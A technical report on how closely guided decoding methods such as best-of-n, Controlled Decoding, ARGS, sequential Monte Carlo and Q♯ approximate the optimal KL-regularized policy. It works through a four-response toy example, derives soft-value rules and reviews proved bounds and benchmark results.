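# Measuring how closely guided decoding approximates the optimal KL-regularized policy

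## The optimal policy, the guided decoder and what "close" means

Guided decoding is a family of methods for steering a language model while it generates text, without changing the model's weights. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the text so far. A guided decoder scores full or partial responses with a second function, usually another neural network, and uses the scores to favour some continuations over others. This takes extra computation during generation, for extra samples or extra calls to the scoring function. The more familiar way to change what a model writes is to retrain it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that its responses score well on a reward model fitted to people's preferences.

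Guided decoding has practical advantages despite that drawback. Developers often have no access to the weights, a situation that *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) addresses for agents built on commercial models. A separate scoring function is also easy to swap or combine with others. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) steers one frozen model with several rewards at once, without further training.

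Retraining and guided decoding can share an objective, which trades reward against closeness to the original model. The best solution has a known formula, in which every response in the original model's distribution is reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Sampling exactly from the resulting distribution usually takes far too much computation for a real language model, so practical decoders approximate it, some by design and others only loosely. Measuring how close a decoder comes to this distribution requires a definition of "close".

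### The objective and the distribution that maximizes it

Here x denotes a prompt and y a complete response. The reference model, π_ref(y | x), is the frozen language model, and the reward r(x, y) is a number assigned to the complete response. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule for choosing what to do. In this report, a policy π is the probability distribution over responses that some procedure produces, so a guided decoder counts as a policy even though it has no trained weights of its own.

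The usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p, q) = E_p[log p(y) − log q(y)]

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over responses drawn from p, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero only when p and q are the same, and infinite when p gives some probability to a response that q never produces. Swapping p and q generally changes its value.

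The KL-regularized objective, for one prompt, is

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref)

with β > 0 setting the price of departing from the reference model. A small β means strong steering. Notation varies here in a way that can trip up a reader: Mudgal and colleagues write λ for the strength of guidance, which is 1/β, whereas *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses λ for β itself.

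Without the penalty the problem has a degenerate solution. The policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response (or on several, if they tie), and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this collapse would occur even with a flawless reward and unlimited exploration. With the penalty, the maximizer is the target distribution

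π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where the partition function Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over responses from the reference model. Z makes the probabilities sum to one, and each prompt has its own.

The proof takes a few lines, and Hwang and colleagues give it in full. Pull β out of the objective and write the KL term as an average log-ratio:

J(π) = β E_π[r/β − log(π/π_ref)] = β E_π[log(π_ref exp(r/β) / π)]

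By the definition of the target, π_ref exp(r/β) equals Z π*. Substituting gives

J(π) = β E_π[log(Z π* / π)] = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

The term β log Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π = π*. So the target is the unique maximizer, its score is J(π*) = β log Z, and for every other policy

J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π, π*)

The left-hand side is the objective gap. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues call it KL-regularized regret in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), and conclude from the identity that optimizing the objective and sampling approximately from the target are the same task. The identity is exact for any π, whether it comes from training or from a decoder, good or bad.

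The gap is in units of reward, and dividing it by β gives the divergence in nats. A gap of 0.1 corresponds to 0.1 nats at β = 1 but 10 nats at β = 0.01, so equal gaps at different values of β do not mean equal closeness. When two decoders run at the same β on the same prompt, log Z cancels from the difference of their scores, so one can rank them by closeness to the target without knowing Z. Calculating how far the better decoder is from the target does require Z, which has to be estimated by separate methods.

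Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the target π* is the posterior. This reading separates two possible failures. The reward may not capture what people want, which makes the target wrong, or the decoder may approximate the target badly. Closeness to π* bears only on the second failure, so a decoder that matched the target perfectly would still reproduce every flaw of the reward model.

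### A four-response example

In a toy case small enough to work by hand, a response consists of two binary tokens and β = 1. The reference model is uniform, so each of the four responses has probability 0.25. The rewards are r(00) = 0, r(01) = 2, r(10) = 1 and r(11) = 1.

The exponentials of the rewards are 1, 7.389, 2.718 and 2.718. Their average is Z = 3.456, and log Z = 1.240. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives the target probabilities: 0.072 for 00, 0.534 for 01, and 0.197 each for 10 and 11. The target has an expected reward of 1.462 and a KL divergence from the reference of 0.222, so J(π*) = 1.462 − 0.222 = 1.240, which agrees with log Z.

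The unsteered reference model has an average reward of 1 and no penalty, so its J is 1 and its gap is 0.240. The log-ratios of reference to target probability for the four responses are 1.240, −0.760, 0.240 and 0.240. Their average under the uniform reference is also 0.240, so the identity holds here.

### Divergence from the reference and divergence from the target

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two KL divergences. KL(π, π_ref) is the penalty in the objective and measures how far the decoder has moved from the original model. KL(π, π*) measures how far the decoder remains from the optimum. A small value of one is no evidence of a small value of the other. The unsteered reference has zero divergence from itself but is 0.240 nats from the optimum, while the optimum is 0.222 nats from the reference.

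Divergence from the target also has two directions, which penalize different mistakes. KL(π, π*), often called the reverse KL, appears in the gap identity and averages over the decoder's own outputs. It is large when the decoder produces responses that are improbable under the target, but it only weakly penalizes leaving responses out. KL(π*, π), the forward KL, averages over the target's outputs and is infinite if the decoder can never produce a response to which the target gives positive probability. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, measure both directions because a method that minimizes the reverse KL may drop whole classes of response, or modes, and this may not show up in the reverse KL alone. The forward KL is harder to measure because it is defined as an average over the target's outputs, and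 the target is hard to sample.

Suppose a decoder in the example never returns 00 but otherwise keeps the target's proportions. Its reverse KL is only 0.075 nats, because 00 has 7% of the target's probability. Its forward KL is infinite.

Some proofs instead use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is symmetric and never exceeds 1, and Pinsker's inequality bounds it by the square root of half the KL divergence. For the reference and target above, it is 0.284, the difference in how often they return 01.

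### From whole responses to next tokens

The formula for π* concerns complete responses, but a language model writes token by token. The target does break down into next-token probabilities, and the link is a quantity called the soft value. For a prefix, meaning a partial response, define

V(prefix) = β log E[exp(r/β)]

where the average runs over the reference model's completions of the prefix. Now add up the target's probability over every response that begins with a given prefix. The sum is π_ref(prefix) exp(V(prefix)/β) / Z. Dividing this expression for the extended prefix by the same expression for the shorter one gives the rule that Rohatgi and colleagues prove as a lemma:

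π*(token | prefix) = π_ref(token | prefix) × exp((V(prefix + token) − V(prefix))/β)

A decoder with access to the exact soft value could sample from the target one token at a time, without search or retries. The soft value of the empty prefix is β log Z, the optimal score. Soft values follow a recursion backwards from the end of the response, in which exp(V/β) at a prefix equals the average of exp(V/β) after the reference model samples one more token. The soft value approaches the best reward still reachable from the prefix as β shrinks, and the mean value, which is the average reward over completions, as β grows.

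In the example, the soft value is 1.434 after a first token of 0 and 1 after a first token of 1. The target policy therefore starts with 0 about 60.7% of the time, even though the average reward is 1 after either token. After 0, the probability of 1 is 0.881, and multiplying the two probabilities gives the 0.534 for the response 01. Starting with 0 is more likely because the rewards that follow it are spread out, and the exponential increases the weight of the good outcome, 2, more than it reduces the weight of the bad one.

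Papers use different names and forms for the soft value V. Rohatgi and colleagues work with exp(V/β), a value function for the tilted distribution. Zhao and colleagues call this exponential, up to a constant, the optimal twist function. Hwang and colleagues use the name soft value but omit the factor β in front of the logarithm.

It is hard to compute because the average runs over all completions, and there are too many to enumerate. In one experiment, Rohatgi and colleagues use a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens and responses of 32 tokens, which allows more than 10^165 distinct responses. Z involves the same kind of sum. Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025) note this in *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*, where they use the optimal policy to reweight finished samples.

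Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method restricted to drawing reference responses and evaluating their rewards can, in general, avoid the heavy computation that enumeration requires. Let C be an upper bound on the ratio of any response's probability under the target to its probability under the reference. Their proof uses a uniform reference model over binary strings and hides a random set of good responses, which make up a fraction 10/C of all strings. Each good response has reward 1, and every other string has reward 0. At β = 1/log C, the target places more than 90% of its probability on the hidden set. With probability at least three quarters, an algorithm that makes at most C/40 reward evaluations never evaluates a good response, and so cannot distinguish this problem from one in which every reward is zero. The number of evaluations must therefore grow in proportion to C, which can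 grow exponentially with response length. An efficient way to compute exact soft values from rewards alone would contradict this result, since it would also make sampling from the target efficient.

In practice people learn an approximation to V. One option is to fit a network that predicts exp(r/β) from the prefix, using finished samples from the reference model. With enough data and a flexible enough network, this converges to exp(V/β), but at small β a few rare, high-scoring completions dominate the average and make the regression hard. Hwang and colleagues instead fit the reward of a single completion from each prefix, which introduces some bias because the network learns the mean value rather than the soft value.

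### The main families of guided decoder

Token reweighting applies the factorization directly. At each step, the decoder multiplies the reference model's next-token probabilities by exp(V̂/β), where V̂ is an estimate of the value after adding that token, then renormalizes and samples. If V̂ is the exact soft value, the decoder samples from the target policy. Mudgal and colleagues use the mean value instead, and derive the rule from a token-by-token objective that they describe as more restrictive than the one for whole responses.

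Best-of-n needs no value estimate. The decoder draws n complete responses from the reference model, scores each with the reward, and returns the one with the highest score. The number n controls the strength of steering. The target policy depends on β, which does not appear in the procedure, so one must specify β before measuring how close best-of-n is to the target.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* introduces soft best-of-n, which also draws n complete responses but then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). For fixed β, its output distribution converges to the target as n grows. As β goes to zero with n fixed, it becomes ordinary best-of-n.

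Blockwise decoding applies best-of-n to short stretches of text. In Mudgal and colleagues' version, the decoder samples K candidate blocks of M tokens, keeps the block that gives the response so far the highest estimated value, and repeats until the response ends. A user can see the first block after M tokens instead of waiting for K complete responses, which matters for long outputs.

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) grows many partial responses, called particles, in parallel. After extending each particle with the reference model, the algorithm weights it by exp((V̂ after − V̂ before)/β) and resamples with replacement, so promising particles get copied and weak ones tend to disappear. At the last step, the algorithm replaces the estimate with the true reward and draws one finished response according to the weights. Zhao and colleagues point out that, because of this last step, errors in the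 intermediate values make the sampler less efficient but don't change the final target distribution, which the output approaches with enough particles. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, analyse the same procedure for targets that reweight the reference by any nonnegative function. For the KL-regularized target, that function is exp(r/β).

Several of these rules are simple enough to evaluate exactly on the four-response example. Since β = 1, the reverse KL to the target equals the objective gap. Best-of-2 breaks ties at random.

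| Policy | Expected reward | KL from reference | J | KL(policy, target) | KL(target, policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.240 | 0.222 |
| Soft best-of-2 | 1.211 | 0.046 | 1.165 | 0.075 | 0.074 |
| Best-of-2 | 1.375 | 0.158 | 1.217 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Target with 00 removed | 1.576 | 0.411 | 1.165 | 0.075 | infinite |
| Always 01 | 2.000 | 1.386 | 0.614 | 0.627 | infinite |
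| Target | 1.462 | 0.222 | 1.240 | 0 | 0 |

Expected reward is a poor measure of closeness here. The policy that always returns 01 has the highest reward in the table but the lowest J, lower even than with no guidance. Soft best-of-2 and the target with 00 removed have the same gap to three decimals, although their rewards differ by more than a third of a point and only soft best-of-2 can produce every response.

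The table also shows that a policy can be on the reward–KL frontier, the highest expected reward attainable at each divergence from the reference, without being close to the target for a chosen β. The target is on the frontier because it maximizes J, so no policy with the same KL can have more reward. Varying β moves the target along the frontier from the reference model, at KL = 0 and reward 1, towards the policy that always returns 01, at KL = log 4 = 1.386 and reward 2. That policy is also on the frontier, but it is 0.627 nats from the target at β = 1.

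### Three sources of distance

A decoder can fall short of the target because its rule leads to a different distribution, because its value estimate is wrong, or because it draws too few samples, and each problem has a different remedy.

When a decoding rule has the wrong limit, extra computation can move its output further from the target. In the example, the gap of best-of-n falls from 0.240 at n = 1 to 0.023 at n = 2, then rises to 0.035 at n = 3 and 0.085 at n = 4, and approaches 0.627 as the output concentrates on 01. At n = 2 it is closer to the target than soft best-of-2, whose rule is correct in the limit, so a wrong limit does not necessarily imply a large distance at the settings people use. Token reweighting with the mean value also uses a wrong rule, however accurately a network has learned that value. Changing only the last step of a correct sampler can turn it into a maximizer.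 Hwang and colleagues derive an SMC sampler that converges to the target, then note that a practitioner who wants only one answer can keep the trajectory with the highest reward.

Even when the decoding rule is right, a seemingly small error in the value estimate can leave the decoder far from the optimal policy, as Rohatgi and colleagues show. In their example, a response has H binary tokens, the reference model is uniform, the reward is the fraction of ones, and β = 1/H. The estimate of exp(V/β) lags by one token, so each prefix receives the correct value of the prefix before it. This estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of two, but it gives every candidate for the next token the same score, so token reweighting reproduces the reference model exactly. The gap is about 0.12 at any length, which at β = 1/H is a divergence of 0.12H nats, or 12 nats for a response of 100 tokens. Drawing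 more responses from this decoder would not help. SMC could still use the lagging scores, because it can discard a bad partial response one token late.

The shortage of samples is the easiest of the three to fix, at least in principle. Soft best-of-2 uses the correct rule and the true reward, so its entire 0.075 gap comes from having only two responses to choose between. The forward KL of soft best-of-n shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the constant grows steeply as β falls. In the limit of very strong steering, n has to exceed one over the reference model's probability of the best response just for that response to appear among the candidates. Perfect value estimates do not always remove the need for samples. Golowich and colleagues prove that standard SMC, even with exact values, can require a number of particles that grows with the square root of the response length, in a setting where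 token reweighting with the same values needs a single pass.

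## Decoding rules that miss the target even with a perfect value estimate

Many published token-level decoders would sample from the wrong distribution even with a perfectly learned guide. Exact soft values are hard to calculate, and scoring every possible next token takes a lot of compute, so designers use approximations that take less. Each approximation has its own limiting distribution, and more training data does not move that distribution closer to the target.

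### The objective behind Controlled Decoding

Mudgal and colleagues call their method Controlled Decoding. Its guide is the mean value, written M here. At each prefix, they score a next-token distribution π by

(1/β) × (average of M after one token drawn from π − M(prefix)) − KL(π, π_ref)

where the KL divergence covers only the next token. They prove that this score has a unique maximizer, proportional to π_ref(token | prefix) exp(M(prefix + token)/β). The result follows from the same rearrangement as the gap identity, applied to one token instead of a whole response.

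The theorem is correct, but it concerns a different objective from J. The mean value is the expected reward if the unsteered reference model writes everything after the next token. The decoder actually keeps steering, which raises the expected reward and adds further KL. The soft value includes both effects. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Q♯* as the highest expected reward attainable from a prefix, net of the KL penalty. Mudgal and colleagues still evaluate their decoder on whole-response KL, and remark that this favours methods trained on the whole-response trade-off.

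Multiplying out the token probabilities shows how the error builds up over a response. Take any guide g, and let C(prefix) be the reference model's average of exp(g/β) over the next token, which is the normalizer at that step. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) writes the log-ratio for Controlled Decoding in essentially this form:

log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = sum over tokens of g(prefix + token)/β − sum over tokens of log C(prefix)

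The decoder matches the target only if the right-hand side equals r(y)/β − log Z. The soft value meets this condition because log C(prefix) equals V(prefix)/β, so each normalizer cancels the score from the previous step, leaving only the final reward and log Z. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) lists this cancellation as a standard property of the KL-regularized optimum and notes that an arbitrary scorer need not have it. With the mean value, log C(prefix) exceeds M(prefix)/β wherever candidate next tokens have different mean values. These surpluses add up, so the decoder underweights responses that pass through many such prefixes.

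### When the mean value is close enough

The exponential is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the average of exp(r/β) is at least exp(average r/β). The soft value is therefore never below the mean value, and the two are equal only when every completion of the prefix earns the same reward. For rewards that vary little compared with β, the difference is approximately

V − M ≈ Var(r)/(2β)

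where the variance runs over the reference model's completions. The decoding rule divides by β once more, so the error in a token's log-weight is about Var(r)/(2β²). Normalization removes any error that all candidates share. The mean value is thus a good guide when β is large relative to the spread of rewards, or when all candidates have about the same spread ahead of them. At the last token it is exact, since no completions remain to average over.

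In the four-response example, both first tokens have a mean value of 1, so mean-value guidance chooses between them 50/50, where the target gives 0.607 to the token 0. The second token comes out right. The resulting policy has an expected reward of 1.381, a KL from the reference of 0.164 and a gap of 0.023, a tenth of the gap without guidance. That is a small error, but it grows quickly as β falls:

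| β | Target's probability of starting with 0 | KL(mean-value decoder, target) | KL(reference, target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.530 | 0.002 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.023 | 0.240 |
| 0.5 | 0.790 | 0.205 | 0.868 |
| 0.25 | 0.965 | 0.996 | 2.650 |

The mean value can also favour the wrong token. Zhou and colleagues prove this with a small tree in which the left branch always gives a reward of 0.1, while the right branch gives 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The mean values are therefore 0.1 and 0.05. At β = 0.1, mean-value guidance multiplies the odds of going left by about 1.6, whereas the target policy multiplies the odds of going right by about 400. As β goes to zero, the reward approaches 0.1 under mean-value guidance and 1 under the target policy.

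Zhou and colleagues add that the mean-value decoder can also have a higher KL from the reference than the target does. But their formula for the target's KL counts only the choice of branch. It omits the choice of the rewarding leaf, which adds log 20, or 3.0 nats. With that term included, the mean-value decoder has the higher KL only if the reference model goes left less than a twentieth as often as it goes right.

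Rewards of 0 or 1, as in mathematics problems with a checkable answer, produce a different kind of error. If the reference model succeeds from a prefix with probability p, the mean value is p and the correct weight is 1 + p(exp(1/β) − 1). Both increase with p, so mean-value guidance ranks the candidates in the same order as the target, but it assigns very different odds. Suppose one token leads to success 60% of the time and another 30%. At β = 0.1, the target multiplies the odds between them by about 2, while mean-value guidance multiplies them by exp(3), or about 20. Lowering β further leaves the target's factor at about 2, but the mean-value factor grows without limit. Mean-value guidance then becomes close to greedy search on the success rate, with a larger KL divergence from the reference model than the target ever reaches.

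The mean value is still in common use. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) write in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* that their method solves for the optimal reward-maximizing policy, but Zhou and colleagues classify it, like Controlled Decoding, as guided by the mean value. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state the optimal token rule in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* but interpret its value term as the expected reward over possible continuations.

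### Reward models applied to unfinished text

ARGS, a decoder that Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, introduced, dispenses with a value network. It takes an ordinary reward model and applies it to the unfinished response:

score(token) = LM(token | prefix) + w × r(prefix + token)

LM is the language model's own score for the token, and the weight w corresponds to 1/β. The greedy version takes the token with the highest score among the language model's k top-ranked tokens, and a stochastic version samples among them. With k = 10 and w = 1.5, the greedy version raised average reward by 19.56% over ordinary greedy decoding on a set of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, as measured by the same reward model that guided the decoding. Raising w beyond a certain point made the reward fall again, which Khanov and colleagues tentatively attribute to a preference for short-term reward.

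Reward models usually learn from pairs of complete responses through the Bradley–Terry loss, which fits the difference between two scores to the probability that people prefer one response to the other. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a model trained this way may give a prefix any score. They write a response's score as a sum of contributions from its tokens, but training constrains only the total, so there are many more unknowns than equations. One valid solution puts the whole reward on the last token and zero on every earlier one. A decoder using it would copy the reference model until the final token, even though the reward model scored complete responses perfectly.

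The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a real network may still generalize sensibly from whole responses to parts, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Rashid and colleagues asked two people which of two truncated summaries looked more promising. The reward model's ranking matched theirs on 80% of full-length pairs, but on only 43% to 50% of pairs cut to a quarter, a half or three quarters of their length. These percentages are rough because there were only 40 pairs, about ten per length. *TreeBoN* (2024) also reports little correlation between a reward model's score for the first third of a response and its score for the whole. In tests by Hu and colleagues on the small model Qwen3-1.7B, ARGS raised the average score on harmful requests from −6.47 to −3.51, but lowered it on general instructions from 1.81 to −9.57. A reward model's scores for prefixes evidently carry some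 information on some tasks but are harmful on others.

Training on prefixes removes the arbitrariness. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) fits the final reward at every prefix with a squared error. The ideal solution is a mean value, the average reward over continuations in the training text, which another model or a person may have written. Rashid and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry loss, cut both responses of a pair to the same length, and give each shortened response the label of the full one. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefix scores then gives the probability that one prefix's continuation beats the other's.

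Rashid and colleagues prove that their decoder still does not sample from the target. For each length i, the prefix scores define a KL-regularized optimum over prefixes of that length, proportional to π_ref(prefix) exp(r(prefix)/β). Dividing the optimum for length i by the optimum for length i − 1 gives their next-token rule, up to a constant. These optima do not describe a single policy, because summing the length-i optimum over its last token gives the length-(i − 1) optimum multiplied by a factor that varies with the prefix. The factor would be constant if the prefix scores obeyed the recursion for soft values, but training does not enforce that recursion. Rashid and colleagues call the ratio a necessary trade-off, since the exact conditional requires a sum over all completions.

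The method did raise reward. Its summaries of Reddit posts averaged 2.36 under a separate reward model, compared with 0.32 for Controlled Decoding, 1.57 for ARGS, 2.20 for best-of-10 and 2.41 for a model trained with PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm. On dialogue it averaged −0.88, which was within the noise of ARGS (−0.97) and far below best-of-10 (0.17). These averages show that consistent prefix scores help the decoder reach higher reward, but they don't show that it gets closer to the target.

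Hu and colleagues' newer training loss again leaves open the gap that Rashid and colleagues identified, because it requires only that the network's outputs, averaged along a response, match the response's reward. A network could satisfy this perfectly by returning zero for every unfinished prefix and T times the reward at the end of a T-token response, but it would not steer decoding before the last token. The trained network evidently learned a more useful solution, since its average score on general instructions was 5.53, compared with 3.13 for a network fitted to the reward at every prefix.

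### Greedy choice, truncation and skipped tokens

A decoder that takes the most probable token at every step misses the target even with exact soft values. It always returns the same response y, so its divergence from the target is −log π*(y). In the example, it always returns 01, and the divergence is 0.627 nats. The divergence grows with length. If the most probable token has a target probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the divergence is 10.5 nats.

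Some methods deliberately avoid sampling. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) combine several models, each tuned for one reward. They start from the KL-regularized optimum for a weighted sum of the rewards, but they cannot compute its normalizer, so they instead look for the response most probable under the reference model among those with enough reward. Greedy search approximates that response one token at a time. A deterministic decoder is a policy that puts all its probability on one response y, so its KL from the reference is −log π_ref(y), although Shi and colleagues say they cannot measure this KL directly because their method yields no sampling policy.

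Truncation, which considers only the likely tokens at each step, is milder and almost universal. According to *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024), it is standard practice, and many scorers need a separate forward pass for every candidate. ARGS and the decoder of Rashid and colleagues score 10 tokens per step, and Zhou and colleagues score 20. A decoder that discards all other tokens can never produce a response that uses one of them at that step, which in practice makes KL(target, decoder) infinite.

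The reverse KL stays finite. With exact soft values, each step adds −log m, where m is the share of the target's probability held by the kept tokens. Losing 1% at each of 200 tokens adds about 2 nats in total. The loss can be much larger at particular steps because decoders select candidates by the reference model's ranking. A token that is rare under the reference model but leads to far better completions may be likely under the target and still be excluded. Zhou and colleagues found that scoring 20 tokens performed about as well as scoring all of them, but similar task performance does not rule out a loss of this size.

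Treating the truncated model as the reference avoids the infinite divergence, but it changes the target, and the matching soft value must then average over the truncated model's completions. Temperature can also change the reference model. Sampling from ARGS scores at temperature τ rescales the reward and raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1/τ, so at any τ other than 1 the decoder steers a sharper or flatter model than the original.

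Hu and colleagues also leave many tokens unsteered and intervene mainly where the reference model is uncertain about the next token. With exact soft values, such a decoder's divergence from the target would be the expected divergence between the reference model's and the target's next-token distributions, summed over the skipped steps. Skipping a step is harmless only if those two distributions agree there. They can differ even where the reference model is confident, because it can be confident in a token that leads to low reward. Hu and colleagues found that steering 20% to 80% of tokens often gave better results than steering all of them. Skipping could never bring a decoder with exact soft values closer to the target, so this finding suggests that their guide does harm at some steps.

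### Logit differences from small tuned models

A small language model can guide decoding without an explicit reward model. Developers train a copy of it with KL-regularized RLHF and compare the tuned copy with the original. If training reached the optimum, β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for a whole response equals the reward minus a constant that depends on the prompt. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual next step, adding the difference between the two small models' logits (their unnormalized log-probabilities for the next token) to the logits of a large frozen model. Normalization removes the unknown partition function.

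Substituting the small models' tuned-to-untuned log-ratio for the reward is sound for whole responses, but generally misses the target when applied token by token. At each token, this log-ratio is (V(prefix + token) − V(prefix))/β, where V is a soft value averaged over the small untuned model's completions. Matching the target requires soft values averaged over the large model's completions. The two sets of values agree if both models would continue every prefix the same way, but then the large model adds little.

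In the four-response example, suppose the large model is uniform as before, but the small untuned model writes 1 after a first token of 0 only 10% of the time. The small model then rarely produces the response 01, so its soft value after 0 is 0.494, compared with 1.434 for the large model. A decoder that adds the small models' logit difference to the large model starts with 0 in 37.6% of cases, instead of the target's 60.7%. This decoder is 0.108 nats from the target, more than four times as far as the mean-value decoder, even though the small model was trained perfectly.

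Kim and colleagues depart further from the formula to avoid training. They run one small model with two system prompts, one neutral and one asking for an attribute such as emotional language, and treat the difference in log-probability as a reward for that attribute. They combine these rewards using weights fitted to 50 to 100 of a user's choices. The two prompts therefore define each attribute's reward, and the mismatch between the small and large models remains.

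### Decoders built on the soft value

Zhou and colleagues built their decoder, also called Q♯, to remove the error that comes from using the mean value. They train a network to predict the whole distribution of rewards over the reference model's completions, then compute the soft value from that distribution. The network does not depend on β, so the same network works at every steering strength. For 0-or-1 rewards, the distribution reduces to the success probability p, so converting a mean-value decoder would require changing only the formula used at decoding time.

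Training alternates between collecting data and fitting the network. For each training example, the current guided decoder writes the start of a response and the reference model finishes it, as the definition of the soft value requires. The network therefore trains on the kind of prefixes it will evaluate during guided decoding.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Q♯ raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 69.1% to 78.4%, with a KL from the reference of 2.65. Controlled Decoding, the mean-value baseline, reached 77.8% with a KL of 6.39. On the harder MATH problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.9% without guidance, 46.7% with Q♯ and 45.3% with Controlled Decoding, and the KL was 8.69 for Q♯ and 26.8 for Controlled Decoding. The two methods differ much more in KL than in accuracy, which is consistent with the over-steering that the mean value causes when rewards are 0 or 1. The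 small accuracy gains over Controlled Decoding are harder to attribute to the soft value, because Zhou and colleagues also list the loss and the repeated data collection as advantages of Q♯, and each added one to two points in their ablations.

Controlled Decoding's use of the mean value did not hurt it on star graphs, a synthetic task in which the model must choose the one path that leads to a goal. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on three graph sizes of between 98.6% and 99.9% for Controlled Decoding and between 97.0% and 99.9% for Q♯. Once the model has picked its first node, success or failure is nearly settled, so the possible rewards have almost no spread and the two methods' guides are nearly the same.

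Q♯ uses the right formula but did not come close to the target on mathematics. With accuracy as the reward, the default β of 0.1 and the reported KL taken as nats per response, its score on GSM8K is J = 0.784 − 0.1 × 2.65 = 0.519. The unsteered model scores about 0.691, and the optimum must score at least as high. Q♯ therefore scores at least 0.17 below the optimum, which at this β puts it at least 1.7 nats from the target. Errors in the learned network may account for part of the distance, and the sampling settings may too. Zhou and colleagues drew all responses at temperature 0.8 and discarded the least likely tokens, up to 10% of the probability at each step.

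Bobbili and colleagues derive a soft value from preferences alone, by comparing random completions with the reference model's greedy completion. The exact formula again averages an exponential over completions, but their implementation predicts the average preference and puts that single number into the formula. This approximation, known as certainty equivalence, reintroduces the kind of error that Jensen's inequality describes. On GSM8K their decoder reached 77.1% with a KL of 6.15, both close to the mean-value baseline. They attribute the high KL to the separate model that supplied the preferences, but the approximation could also have contributed.

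## Proved bounds on the distance to the target

Even a decoder that uses the right formula has to rely on a learned estimate of the soft value and a limited number of samples. Several groups have proved bounds on how far such a decoder can end up from the target. Most of their theorems measure the error of an estimate V̂ as a ratio. The relative error is ε if exp(V̂/β) is always within a factor of 1 + ε of exp(V/β). If V̂ is off by e, in units of reward, then exp(V̂/β) is off by a factor of exp(e/β). An error of 0.05 therefore becomes a factor of 1.05 at β = 1 and 1.65 at β = 0.1.

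### How value errors build up over a response

Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate the build-up with an alphabet of three tokens, a, b and c. The reference model picks each of H tokens uniformly at random, and the task is to avoid c. The factor exp(r/β) is 1 for a response without c and 0 for any other, so the target is uniform over strings of H a's and b's. If a prefix without c has n tokens left to generate, its correct value is (2/3)^n, the chance that the reference model avoids c in all of them. The flawed estimate is too high by a factor of 1 + ε when the prefix ends in a, and correct otherwise.

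Token reweighting with this estimate never writes c, but it writes a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2. At ε = 0.1 that is 52.4%. The bias is hard to notice at any one token, but it always points the same way, so the number of a's in a long response gives it away. The bias shifts the average count by about εH/4, while the standard deviation of the count is only √H/2. The total variation distance from the target is therefore of order ε√H, until it approaches its maximum of 1. For ε = 0.1:

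| Length H | Total variation distance | KL(decoder, target) in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 11.3 |

With a tenfold better estimate (ε = 0.01), the distance is still only about 0.20 at 10,000 tokens. With a much worse estimate (ε = 1) and H = 100, strings with no more than 50 a's make up over half of the target's probability, but the decoder produces each of them at most 1/360 as often as the target does.

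Rohatgi and colleagues give a KL-regularized version in an appendix, in which avoiding c earns a reward of 1 and the soft value is too high by e after every a. They state that the objective gap grows at least in proportion to H times the smaller of e and β. This overstates the growth when e is small compared with β, because the proof drops the negative terms of each KL sum. For e/β = 0.1 and a prefix that already contains c, the proof's lower bound is 0.022 nats per token, but the true divergence is 0.0011. When e is small, the gap grows linearly with length but quadratically with e.

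The same square appears in the worst case. With κ = 1 + ε, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that token reweighting is always within H√(2 log κ) of the target in total variation. They use a limit of 2 log κ on the KL divergence that each token adds. This limit can be tightened, because reweighting a distribution by factors between 1/κ and κ moves it by at most (log κ)²/2 nats. The whole response is therefore at most H(log κ)²/2 nats from the target, and by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most √H (log κ)/2. This matches the growth rate of the three-token example up to a constant.

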